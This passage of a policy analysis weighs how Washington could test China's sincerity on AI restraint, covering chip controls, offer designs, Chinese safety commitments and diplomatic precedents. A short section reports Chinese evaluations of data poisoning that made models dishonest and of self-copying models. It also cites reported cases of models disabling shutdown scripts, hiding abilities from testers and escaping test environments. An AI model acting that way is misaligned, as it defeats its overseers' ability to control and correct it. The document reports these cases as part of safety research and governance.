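The essay also combined a slowdown, which Beijing might have wanted, with chip restrictions, which it certainly did not. Beijing's anger could have been about the restrictions alone. If 90% of sincere Chinese governments and 95% of insincere ones would have criticised such an essay, the criticism would lower a 50% estimate of China's sincerity to about 49%. The ministries' reaction to Amodei was also a poor guide to whether Beijing would talk to Washington, since the Chinese government agreed to an AI dialogue and an incident channel later that month.

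### Leverage or containment

Supporters argue that without export controls, China would have little reason to make a deal. McGuire wants to widen the American lead before bargaining. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published during the May summit, similarly argues that Chinese companies stay close to the frontier through smuggled chips, chips rented in other countries and distillation, and that if Washington closed off these routes, it could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months and gain leverage over Beijing on AI governance. Anthropic also argues that in a close race, companies would feel more pressure to skip safety work and governments would be reluctant to regulate them. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, also favors extending the lead, to allow more time for managing risks and to strengthen the American position in negotiations.

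80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* argues that China could not keep up in AI without American help. It estimates that the United States has about 16 times China's AI compute, more than double the ratio Epoch AI gives. If China is that dependent, it has a lot to gain from a deal that eases export controls, but Beijing might bargain for chips without caring much about restraint.

In the AP story, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis described the difficulty from Beijing's side. If Washington wants cooperation on frontier safety while restricting China's access to frontier compute, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" She added that each country wants to stop the other from gaining a technological chokepoint over it. Chinese officials could see a mutual slowdown that left the controls in place as one more chokepoint.

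Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, has a further objection. On a visit to Washington, she heard from several people that stricter controls would make the United States more comfortable with pacing, but nobody had a clear answer when she asked how far ahead was far enough. She argues that anxiety about China matters more than measured capability. The American lead on benchmarks has held up, yet people who worry about losing it point to China's engineers, electricity or data, which she thinks would matter little during a slowdown. If no lead ever feels safe, "get ahead first" becomes a permanent reason to do nothing, and Beijing could fairly conclude that the promised negotiation would never come.

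Supporters could answer Qian by committing to make a specific offer once the lead reached twelve months, the low end of Anthropic's wide range of 12 to 24 months. This would at least give the policy an end point, and Beijing would know that tighter controls were meant to lead to an agreement. But Beijing would also know that catching up faster would let it avoid making that agreement from a weak position, so it might invest more in its own chips.

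Washington may not need such a long lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December 2026, estimates that China is six or seven months behind but would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States, including through distillation and copying techniques that American companies have already proved. Since a slower United States would leave China less to follow, the article concludes that limits on American compute or on automated AI research would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. If that is right, Washington could offer a modest slowdown without adding new chip restrictions to compensate.

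The controls also affect how much Washington can learn from an answer. In the earlier example, 40% of sincere governments and 10% of insincere ones would match a demanding offer. Suppose fear of containment cuts the first figure to 20%. A match would then raise the estimated chance that China is sincere from 50% to 67%, instead of to 80%. A refusal would lower it to 47%, instead of to 40%. But controls can also make cheating less attractive, because a country with fewer chips makes less secret progress each month. If that cut the second figure to 5%, a match would again raise the estimate to 80%. Nobody knows which effect is larger. In either case, more sincere governments would refuse, so American officials should draw weaker conclusions from a refusal than they would without the controls.

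### Four ways to handle chips in an offer

Washington could attach any of four chip policies to the same restraint, such as a sixty-day delay in larger training runs.

| Design | What Washington offers | Risk to the US lead | Why a sincere China might refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave controls outside the offer | Only the delay | None beyond the delay | The pledge looks like another way to hold China back |
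| Promise not to tighten | No new controls while the pledge lasts | Existing loopholes stay open longer | The present controls remain |
| Trade relief for verified restraint | A limited quantity of chips or rented compute | Large if China gets the compute and then cheats | It distrusts the supply or objects to inspectors |
| Offer defensive AI tools | Supervised use of American models to find software flaws | Small unless China copies the models | It would have to reveal its weaknesses |

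If Washington left chip controls outside the offer, American officials would say that the pledge concerned training runs and that chip policy was a separate matter. Sheehan, who opposes trading chips for safety measures, would probably prefer this approach. If China matched the delay and inspectors confirmed it, Washington would have fairly good evidence that Beijing valued restraint for its own sake, because Beijing would have received nothing beyond the American delay. A refusal would be weak evidence of bad faith, since a sincere government might also refuse because of the controls.

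Washington would also have to avoid surprise chip restrictions during the sixty days. In November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres while the two governments were preparing for AI talks. If it did something similar again, Chinese officials would be unlikely to accept that chip policy was separate from the offer.

The president could promise not to add chip restrictions as long as both countries kept the pledge. The text would have to state that prosecuting smugglers under existing law did not count as tightening. This would address Beijing's fear of an ever-growing list of controls, which Garcia Herrero identified as one of its motives for talking.

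The promise would do little harm over sixty days, but over several years it could let Chinese companies exploit every gap in the present rules. The president also cannot bind Congress. In the spring, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the MATCH Act, which would bring allied countries' controls on chipmaking equipment into line with American ones. The president could promise to veto such a bill, but Congress could override him.

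An insincere government would also like this offer, because it would keep the loopholes open. Beijing's matching the pledge would therefore be somewhat weaker evidence of sincerity than under the first design. A refusal would be stronger evidence of insincerity, because Beijing could no longer say that the United States would use the delay to tighten the controls, though it could still object to the existing ones.

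**Trading relief for verified restraint.** In this trade, China would get a limited number of chips once inspectors confirmed that it was keeping the pledge. The Fudan researchers call chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI dialogue. A small trade like this would fit the gradual, technical negotiations over chips that they expect instead of a single sweeping deal.

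The timing of chip deliveries can determine whether a government that plans to cheat accepts the pledge. In the earlier example, detection after six months left such a government with a gain of 6 units against an expected loss of 8, so it refused. If it also received chips worth 3 units on the first day, it would gain 9 and accept. If the chips came only after six months, and only if it had escaped the penalty (a one-in-two chance), they would add 1.5 units on average, for a total gain of 7.5, and it would refuse again.

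Washington cannot take back chips once they are in China. The 75,000 H200s it approved for a single buyer could complete a training run with GPT-5's estimated compute in about ten days, at the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume. Letting China rent chips in other countries would be safer, since the host could cut off access after a violation. This resembles the escrow Patell and Guest proposed for the United States. But the Commerce Department restricted this kind of access in November.

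Beijing might accept the offer just to get the compute, so American officials should pay more attention to the inspections it allows than to the acceptance. A refusal would be hard to interpret after the H200 episode, because Beijing might prefer its own chips whatever it thought about AI safety.

American companies could let Chinese software developers use their models under supervision to find and fix security flaws, without handing over the models' weights. The benefit could be large. Anthropic says its Mythos Preview model helped the Firefox web browser's developers fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025.

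US policy has moved in the opposite direction. Anthropic has barred companies with majority Chinese ownership since September 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* says that in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. It also mentions reports that Anthropic had placed engineers with the National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran. After such reports, few Chinese officials would want to upload the code of a bank or power company to Anthropic.

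The two governments could start with open-source software that both countries use and anyone can already inspect. American companies would scan it and share the repairs, and Chinese developers could propose which programs to examine first. If China took part, that would suggest it was worried about AI-enabled attacks, as Chen's essay implies, but it would be weak evidence about whether China would slow down its own AI. If China demanded the model's weights, or enough of its answers for distillation, that would suggest more interest in the model than in the repairs. If Beijing refused to cooperate even on public code, the reason could still be distrust, but not fear of exposing secret systems.

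Washington would learn more by changing only the chip terms between offers. It could first propose the sixty-day delay, leaving chip controls out of the deal, and if China refused, propose the same delay with a promise not to tighten them. If China matched the second offer, that would suggest the prospect of tighter controls had been the obstacle. A second refusal would make that explanation less likely, although the existing controls, secrecy or bad timing could still be the reason. However, Beijing might learn to refuse every first offer in the hope of a better one. Washington could avoid that by presenting both versions together, perhaps with a longer delay attached to the promise, and letting China choose.

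## What a Chinese signature on a safety commitment shows

Several Chinese AI companies have already promised in writing to manage the most serious risks of their models. American officials can compare those promises with what the companies did afterwards to judge how much a Chinese signature on a larger pledge would be worth.

### The Seoul and domestic commitments

On 21 May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises by sixteen companies. A UK government press release named Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, among them. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies beforehand, but Zhipu was the only Chinese frontier developer to sign.

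Each company promised to set thresholds above which a model's risks would be intolerable, explain how it would test for those risks, and publish a framework for managing them. If safeguards cannot keep the remaining risk below the thresholds, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", as reprinted in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*. This is a real rule for stopping, but a weak one, because each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them.

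The companies were supposed to have their frameworks ready for the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Three days earlier, the UK government added more names to its list, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025) identified the Chinese developer MiniMax as one of them. Another Chinese developer, 01.AI, had joined by March.

In December 2024 most large Chinese developers signed a different text, the AI Safety Commitments of the AI Industry Alliance, a consortium that works under the guidance of China's industry ministry. The seventeen signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024). They promised to set up risk teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses, protect data and infrastructure, and disclose their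 models' limitations.

Singer found that some of the language in the Chinese commitments was identical to the Seoul text. The main difference was that the Seoul commitments centred on red lines and what a company would do if it reached one, while the Chinese ones did not. He suggested that Beijing might have considered red lines too restrictive when it was trying to reassure technology companies after an earlier crackdown.

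In July 2025 the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutions that serves as the country's AI safety institute, launched an extended version, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). Under it, companies would test models before releasing or updating them, set "realistic" risk baselines, and take precautions with open-source models. New clauses covered the misuse of AI in frontier fields and international cooperation. But none of the seven commitments would require a company to slow down or stop if a model exceeded a baseline, and none covered a model that escaped its developer's control.

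### What the companies did afterwards

Zhipu had almost nine months to publish a framework before the Paris summit. In March 2025 METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI among the signatories that had published nothing, and METR still listed all three in December. MiniMax and 01.AI had joined so late that missing the Paris deadline means little, but joining late is much less of an excuse for having published nothing ten months after the summit.

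The table shows what public evidence had established about each company's position by late 2026. "None confirmed" does not rule out a policy that is unpublished or was published only recently.

| Developer | Text signed | Risk framework | Dangerous-capability tests | Rule for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu AI | Seoul and domestic | None by December 2025; none confirmed since | Says it runs safety evaluations; British officials tested its hacking ability | Promised at Seoul; no thresholds confirmed |
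| MiniMax | Seoul | None by December 2025; none confirmed since | None confirmed | Promised in the Seoul text; no thresholds confirmed |
| 01.AI | Seoul | None by December 2025; none confirmed since | None confirmed | Promised in the Seoul text; no thresholds confirmed |
| DeepSeek | Domestic | None confirmed | British officials tested its hacking ability; no tests of its own confirmed | None confirmed |
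| Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei | Domestic | None confirmed | None confirmed | None confirmed |
| Moonshot | None confirmed | None confirmed | British and American officials tested its hacking ability; no tests of its own confirmed | None confirmed |

Zhipu's own account is more favourable. In *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, Zhipu said that the version of its latest flagship model it released was the same one that went through the final round of safety evaluations. OpenAI gave the same answer, but explained that it had tested an earlier version and then confirmed the automated results on the final one. Outsiders cannot check what Zhipu's evaluations covered because the tests are not published.

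Zhipu may also have become more cautious. In September 2026, AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the research group Concordia AI, described GLM-5.3 as a "staged model release". If Zhipu held the model back to check for dangerous abilities, it gave up some users and publicity for safety, which is much closer to what it promised in Seoul. But a company might also stage a release so it can sell access before giving the weights away.

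American signatories have a better record of publishing safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve published frameworks, nine of them from American companies or their subsidiaries and none from China. By December 2025, nine of the eleven American signatories had published one. Inflection AI had not, and IBM had only summarised its existing practices. Some of the nine were late. A month after the Paris summit, Nvidia had published nothing and xAI had only a draft.

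However, publishing a framework is a low bar. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies against 65 criteria, many adapted from nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that their frameworks fell short. It is also unclear how far companies follow their frameworks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), Anthropic and xAI reported that they had substantially implemented theirs, OpenAI was still implementing its own, and the position at Google DeepMind and Meta was unclear.

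Companies have continued to revise these documents. Google DeepMind (2025) added a new type of capability level to its framework in April 2026, and Meta has issued a second version of its own, *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2*. But Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concluded that the American frameworks had "weak teeth", because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. It urged Anthropic to reverse a change in version 3.0 of its policy, the version that dropped its earlier commitment to pause. OpenAI had already reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a risky model without comparable ones.

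American companies therefore mostly did the easy part of their Seoul promises, which was to publish something, but two of the leading ones loosened the hard part. Their Chinese counterparts had not done the easy part by the end of 2025. The difference is real, but it is a poor basis for calling China insincere. Anyone who infers insincerity from Zhipu's missing framework would have to explain why Inflection's does not show the same about the United States.

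A missed promise can be more informative than the signature. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance that a company intends to keep a pledge, and that 90% of companies that intend to keep it would sign, as would 80% of those that don't. A signature raises the estimated chance that the company is sincere only from 50% to 53%. Now suppose that 70% of sincere signatories would publish a framework within eighteen months, compared with 30% of the others. Publication raises the estimate to 72%, and a missing framework lowers it to 33%. Drafters could therefore make a pledge more informative by requiring signatories to complete a public task by a set date, such as publishing test results within ninety days.

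### Whose intentions a signature reveals

A Chinese company might sign because its managers fear what their models could do. Zhipu's signature is the most likely example, since other Chinese companies did not accept the same invitation. Signatures on the domestic commitments are weaker evidence of managers' own views, because refusing to join an effort the industry ministry backed could have been awkward.

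If the ministry wanted China's leading companies to sign, the seventeen signatures are mostly evidence of that one decision, not of seventeen separate ones. Singer considers the ministry's backing important. Earlier work by the same alliance, including a "self-discipline" pledge, helped lay the foundations for binding Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. So although the domestic text demands less than the Seoul text, it may be a better guide to what Chinese regulators will do.

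Companies that want foreign customers have another reason to sign, and the 2025 framework was clearly written with foreign readers in mind. Its Chinese version calls self-discipline a key to gaining society's trust (社会信任), which the English version renders as "the trust of the international community".

The companies that signed only the domestic text may have disliked the Seoul commitments' foreign origin more than their content. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises a May 2026 article by Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively" into compliance frameworks that the United States defined alone. Washington should therefore be careful about assuming that those who refuse to sign an American text also reject the restraint in it.

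All these motives lead to the same signature, so we can learn little from it about why a company signed. Even a sincere promise from a company does not bind the Chinese government. If Zhipu stopped at a threshold, Beijing could give Zhipu's chips to another laboratory or order Zhipu to continue. A signature from the government itself would commit the party that can make those decisions, but the government might not keep its word either. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme.

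### Statements by Chinese officials and scientists

MIRI, which wants the United States and China to halt work on superintelligence, has collected evidence about the Chinese government itself. Its *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a three-page memo from July, quotes Xi Jinping's call that month for measures "to forestall loss of control". It also quotes China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, who told the Security Council in 2023 that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

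The scientists in the memo go further. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed a 2023 call to pause giant AI experiments and has warned that AI could cause human extinction. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist, has called for attention to "existential risks". Both are in the leadership of CnAISDA, so people with strong fears about AI hold positions in an institution Beijing has approved.

MIRI's proposed agreement would be pointless without China, so MIRI has an interest in showing that China is willing. That doesn't make its quotations false, and many of its footnotes lead to official texts. But MIRI set out to compile statements that show a desire to coordinate, and it left out less encouraging ones, such as the Chinese delegation's complaints at the 2024 talks in Geneva.

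Even in the selected statements, officials do not offer to slow down. They ask for rules, a global framework and a role for the United Nations. Xi did accept one limit when he agreed with Biden in 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons, but keeping to it would not slow AI development. The memo is decent evidence that fear of losing control of AI is respectable in Beijing. It is much weaker evidence that the government would keep a bargain, and it does not cover whether Chinese companies have kept their promises.

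### Evidence that costs more than a signature

China already makes companies pass checks before they offer AI services to the public. AI Safety in China's *2024 in Review* reports that the government had registered 302 such systems by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. The process resembles licensing, but it tests for forbidden content, discrimination and other domestic concerns. It shows that Beijing can impose tests on its companies when it cares enough about the result. If it extended mandatory tests to hacking, biological weapons or self-replication, companies would bear a real burden, and Washington would learn more about Beijing's intentions than it has from any of the signatures.

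Chinese researchers are already running tests of that kind. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, evaluates frontier models for several dangers. To test for hacking, the researchers added 17 complex scenarios to a set of simulated environments. They also found that contaminating 1 to 5% of a model's data was enough to make it dishonest in unrelated areas. Finally, they tested whether agents changed for the worse as they expanded their own memory and tools, and whether models could copy themselves.

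These tests require skilled staff and compute, and the results can embarrass Chinese developers, so they are better evidence of concern than a signature. They also build skills China would need to enforce a capability threshold. But a laboratory's report does not oblige DeepSeek or Alibaba to do anything, and an insincere government would want to know about these dangers too.

The government's most detailed account of the dangers comes from TC260, which *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls China's most influential AI standards body. TC260 issued a new safety framework on 14 September 2026 under the guidance of the cyberspace regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 released").

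TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says in its preface that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating pace. It calls for vigilance about whether AI's speed and direction will exceed what people can foresee and control. It also lists reported cases of models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from testers, and broke out of isolated test environments into outside systems to improve their scores. The last case closely resembles the Hugging Face break-in.

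This is much more specific than anything in the domestic commitments. Two months after Xi's speech, TC260 also repeated his list of remedies almost word for word: laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, to keep AI always under human control. This suggests that Xi's line is reaching the people who write technical standards. It also means the speech and this part of the framework should not count as two independent signs of concern.

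Other passages weigh against a slowdown. TC260 calls promoting AI innovation the first priority. Its list of safety risks includes countries that use technological monopolies and export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. A Chinese official could therefore follow the framework faithfully and conclude that making AI safer required more Chinese chips.

The framework is guidance, so a developer that ignores it breaks no law. It is also useful in diplomacy. TC260 published it in Chinese and English, and Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun cited it the day after its release, when reporters asked about American warnings over AI. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reported that he described the framework's measures as recommendations.

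Binding rules may follow. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that China has begun drafting a mandatory national safety standard for AI agents, which Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, said would be the first in the world. In May three Chinese agencies had already named "operational loss of control" as a risk and told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents.

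How useful the standard is as evidence of Chinese intentions will depend on what developers must do when an agent fails it. Little would change if they only had to write a report. If they had to withdraw the agent, or stop training its successor until they had fixed the problem, Beijing would be accepting somewhat slower AI development to reduce the danger. American officials could then watch whether regulators enforced the rule against a company as important as Alibaba or DeepSeek.

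## Reading silence, delay and partial answers

Chinese companies and standards bodies have put promises and warnings in writing, but an American offer of restraint might not get so definite a response. Beijing could say nothing for months, praise the idea without adopting it, or do part of what Washington asked and deny that it was responding. American officials would still have to decide whether to extend a sixty-day delay in larger training runs, and they could easily interpret Beijing's silence as confirming what they already expected.

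### Six explanations for no clear answer

The table gives six reasons why Beijing might not answer clearly, each with an observation that would favour it over the others.

| Explanation | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Beijing does not want to restrain Chinese AI | It also ignores the same limit when a neutral government proposes it, with chip relief and light inspections added |
| It distrusts Washington | It responds once Congress has written the American half into law, although China's half has not changed |
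| It fears locking in weakness | It ignores a freeze at present levels but is willing to discuss a common ceiling |
| The person who made the offer had no authority | It responds when the president or the Treasury secretary sends the same text |
| Officials in Beijing have not agreed on an answer | They ask for details or more time, or two ministries say different things |
| It has answered in private | American negotiators report a reply, or Chinese conduct changes on the right date without an announcement |

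The cold reception for Amodei's essay fits the fourth explanation, since he could not negotiate for the United States. Several explanations can be true at once. A government that distrusts Washington will probably take longer to agree on an answer, because no ministry wants to be blamed for trusting the Americans.

Distrust may be the hardest obstacle to overcome with small steps. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argued that Western governments tend to think rules and transparency can gradually build trust, while Chinese diplomats more often want trust before they cooperate. If she is right, even a sincere China might leave several American first steps unanswered, because those steps are meant to build the trust that Beijing wants first. Her claim about two diplomatic cultures is broad, and the incident channel the governments agreed in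 September is a counterexample. Xiao herself thinks limited technical cooperation is possible without much trust.

A private answer might be sincere, and it could spare Chinese leaders the embarrassment of seeming to obey Washington. But a government that planned to cheat would also prefer to answer privately, because nobody could later point to a public promise it had broken.

### The anti-satellite test halt

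On 18 April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would conduct no more destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly up from Earth and hit a satellite. She called on other countries to make the same commitment, according to the White House's *Vice President Harris Advances National Security Norms in Space* (2022). The tests scatter debris that endangers everyone's satellites.

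Osgood would have recognised this as a good first step. Washington announced it publicly, did not make it depend on a reply, and chose something that others could check. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022) quotes the State Department as calling the commitment "verifiable and attributable by many parties". The United States also gave up little. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) noted that the wording still allowed it to fire anti-satellite missiles at simulated targets, and that it had not said since the Cold War that it intended to field a dedicated weapon of this type.

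China responded within weeks, according to *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests* (Sooi, 2023), which draws on governments' statements and interviews with officials and experts from several countries. At UN talks in May 2022, China said it welcomed arms control in space but thought the American commitment was too narrow and might be a way of "seeking advantage under the guise of arms control". On 26 October it joined Russia and others in calling the commitment "a step in the right direction" but "insufficient". Six days later its delegation called the initiative "a cheat move".

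The UN General Assembly then voted on a resolution that called on all countries to make the commitment as "an urgent, initial measure". According to the voting record in the General Assembly's *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing* (2022), it passed on 7 December by 155 votes to nine, with nine abstentions. China voted against it.

Chinese representatives objected that the resolution had no legal force and left out the development, production, deployment and use of the weapons. They also said they preferred the draft treaty on space weapons that China and Russia had proposed. That reason is less convincing than it sounds because, as France observed, the draft did not deal with threats launched from the ground, such as these missiles. A Chinese expert told Sooi that, given the state of geopolitics, it was "very hard for China to support a United States initiative and vice-versa".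 The expert also said that people were wrong to assume a country that objected to the resolution was planning a test, since it might just want to keep the option as a deterrent.

China's later conduct supports the expert on that point. The Secure World Foundation's December 2024 fact sheet, *Chinese Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing*, reports that China had tested this kind of capability more than a dozen times since 2005, but that only the test of 11 January 2007 left long-lived debris. The later tests were non-destructive, which the American commitment would have allowed, so China was apparently doing what the commitment required even though it refused to make it.

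However, China had already gone fifteen years without a destructive test when Harris spoke, so its restraint afterwards was not an answer to her. It may not have needed more tests, since the U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* says that the missile China tested in 2007 developed into an operational system.

Four of the six explanations fit badly. Harris could speak for the US government, Beijing answered too quickly for slow coordination to explain much, and its answer was public. Fear of locking in weakness is a better explanation for countries that have never tested such a missile than for China, although Chinese delegates complained about American military superiority in space. That leaves distrust and a wish to keep the option open, which we cannot tell apart from the record. If China had supported an identical commitment proposed by a country such as Brazil, distrust would have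 been the better explanation.

The pledges of the countries that did join are also poor evidence of sincerity. By October 2023, 37 countries had made the commitment, and the Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium* shows that the number had barely grown by 2025. Only the United States, China, Russia and India have ever destroyed a satellite with a direct-ascent missile, and the last three had not joined when Sooi wrote. Every country that followed the United States was therefore giving up something it had never done.

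An AI pledge could cause the same confusion, so American officials would need to estimate beforehand what Chinese companies would do anyway.

### Human control of weapons decisions

In the summer of 2022 the United States, Britain and France told a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep humans in control of all actions critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. China made no matching statement at the time. Xi's agreement with Biden in Lima came more than two years later, in November 2024.

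China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay, describes the Lima understanding as a brief, non-binding joint statement, but its footnote cites the White House's summary of the meeting. The difference matters when citing Lima as a precedent, because an American summary is weaker evidence of what China accepted than a text both governments approved.

China's two-year wait is hard to explain as unwillingness. China gave up very little by agreeing, since neither government seems to have wanted a machine to make the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both accepted the same rule, so it did not lock either into a weaker position. Distrust and slow coordination are more plausible explanations. The two governments held their first formal talks on AI only six months before the Lima meeting, so for most of the two years they had no regular place to discuss the issue. The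 form of the agreement may also have mattered, because in 2022 China would have been endorsing a position that three Western nuclear powers had already written, whereas in Lima Xi could present the same idea as something he had worked out with an American president as an equal.

The understanding that Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit is harder to assess because his wording varied. He told CNBC on 20 November 2026 that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. According to The Straits Times, he also said in the same interview that AI should not act alone in "major military actions" and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the others might not.

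VOA noted that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that AI must always remain under human control, but does not mention military decisions. Xi may have agreed in private, or Bessent may have turned a general remark into a specific commitment, which would have suited him because he was presenting the agreement as one of the trip's main achievements.

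That day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also reaffirmed in a joint declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). Since the leaders put this in writing but not military AI, China could have deliberately kept military AI out of the text. But the nuclear sentence was an old formula that needed no new drafting, while a sentence on military AI would have raised the question of what "major" meant. The Chinese army might also have objected. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act faster than its opponents.

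A written text from the next round of talks would be evidence of slow coordination rather than reluctance. Reluctance would become more likely if Chinese officials kept discussing the subject but never accepted a definition. For now, Bessent's account is some evidence that Xi is willing to talk about military AI, but very little evidence that the Chinese army has accepted a limit.

### Trump's conciliatory gestures

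Trump has made many friendly gestures towards China in his second term. In *Why Beijing isn't taking the bait with Trump* (2026), Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings, lists public praise for Xi, talk of the two countries as a "G2", softer language on Taiwan, and permission for Nvidia to sell better chips to China. In the same period, his administration restricted imports of Chinese drones and robots, threatened tariffs and sanctions, and worked with other countries to reduce their dependence on Chinese minerals.

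Beijing gave Trump little in return. During Trump's visit in May, Xi never publicly returned his compliments, and China arranged no signing ceremony for the business deals. China also publicly rejected the "G2" idea. Trump's side had expected China to buy 500 Boeing aircraft, but Beijing indicated it would buy 200. After Trump raised the cases of two prisoners, China released the pastor Ezra Jin but made no concession on the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai.

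Hass gives four reasons, which he says may overlap. Chinese leaders think their position is improving, so they want to gain time and concede as little as possible to keep relations calm. They doubt that Trump's friendliness will last, partly because he turned on China in 2020 after praising a trade deal and because he leaves office in January 2029. They may give more weight to competitive measures and published strategies than to what he says. And Xi is busy at home with a slowing economy, a Party congress in autumn 2027 and an anti-corruption campaign that has made officials afraid to take initiative.

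The last of these is a form of slow coordination, and the two before it are forms of distrust. Confidence is close to the fear of locking in weakness, though it could also make restraint unattractive on any terms. But slow coordination does not explain everything. Under the trade truce of October 2025, China was supposed to restore exports of rare earths and magnets, and American officials complained that it was "only partly meeting its obligations". Hass points out that restoring these exports was entirely within the Chinese government's control.

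Some of Beijing's answers were easy to miss. It approved no purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips during the May visit or just afterwards, but by September it had quietly let several large companies start buying limited quantities. In November, Xi met Trump at Shenzhen airport, returning the welcome Trump had given him near Washington two months earlier. It was reportedly the first time since he became president in 2013 that Xi had met a foreign leader's plane, according to the aggregator Head Topics' *Xi Jinping and Donald Trump Meet in Shenzhen to Stabilize Trade Relations* (2026). If so, he reciprocated with an unusual ceremonial gesture that required almost no concession from him.

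Trump did not announce his gestures as a series, set a date for a response or say what would count as one. They were therefore not first steps in Osgood's sense, and the outcome should not be counted as a failed test of Chinese intentions. An American official can call the purchase of 200 aircraft a 40% response to Trump's goodwill, while a Chinese official can call it an ordinary purchase. China's guarded response is better evidence of how Beijing might receive a future offer than of its intentions. Friendly words alone seem to get very little from Beijing, particularly when other parts of the US government are taking unfriendly actions.

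### What to write down before making an offer

American officials could avoid much of this confusion by recording, before they make the offer, how they will interpret the response. If they later changed their minds, they would at least have to explain why. For the sixty-day delay, they would need to settle four things.

**Who must answer.** A reply from Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who set up the AI dialogue with Bessent, would count, as would one from Xi, but a newspaper editorial or a professor's interview would not. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson's remark would show that Beijing had noticed the offer but might not reflect a decision. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University, quoted in the Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), said after the Shenzhen meeting that working teams should put the leaders' understandings into practice. An offer that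 goes only to those teams may therefore stall until a leader approves the idea.

A single deadline is probably too crude. Washington could privately ask for an acknowledgement within two weeks and a substantive reply by day 45, which would leave fifteen days to decide on an extension. Officials should avoid periods when Chinese leaders are preoccupied, such as the weeks around the 2027 Party congress.

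They should also agree not to treat the silence as evidence if Washington announces new chip restrictions in the meantime. The November rule on remote access came three days before Trump met Xi, and two Chinese ministries objected. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the National Security Council and Bessent's Treasury Department had directed and written the rule, so Beijing could not dismiss it as the work of an agency acting on its own.

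**What counts as partial reciprocity.** The table gives some possible Chinese responses and one way to treat each.

| Chinese response | What it shows | American reply |
|---|---|---|
| A general statement in favour of AI safety | Almost nothing | Let the delay expire |
| Detailed questions about how to measure a training run | Some willingness to bargain | Answer them, and extend by two weeks at most |
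| No larger runs, but no announcement | Little, unless a company had been about to start one | Ask privately whether it was deliberate |
| An announced delay of thirty days | Willingness to accept a real but smaller limit | Extend by the same thirty days if officials can check it |
| A different restraint, such as holding back an open-weight release | Depends on what the developer gives up | Compare it with a list of acceptable substitutes |

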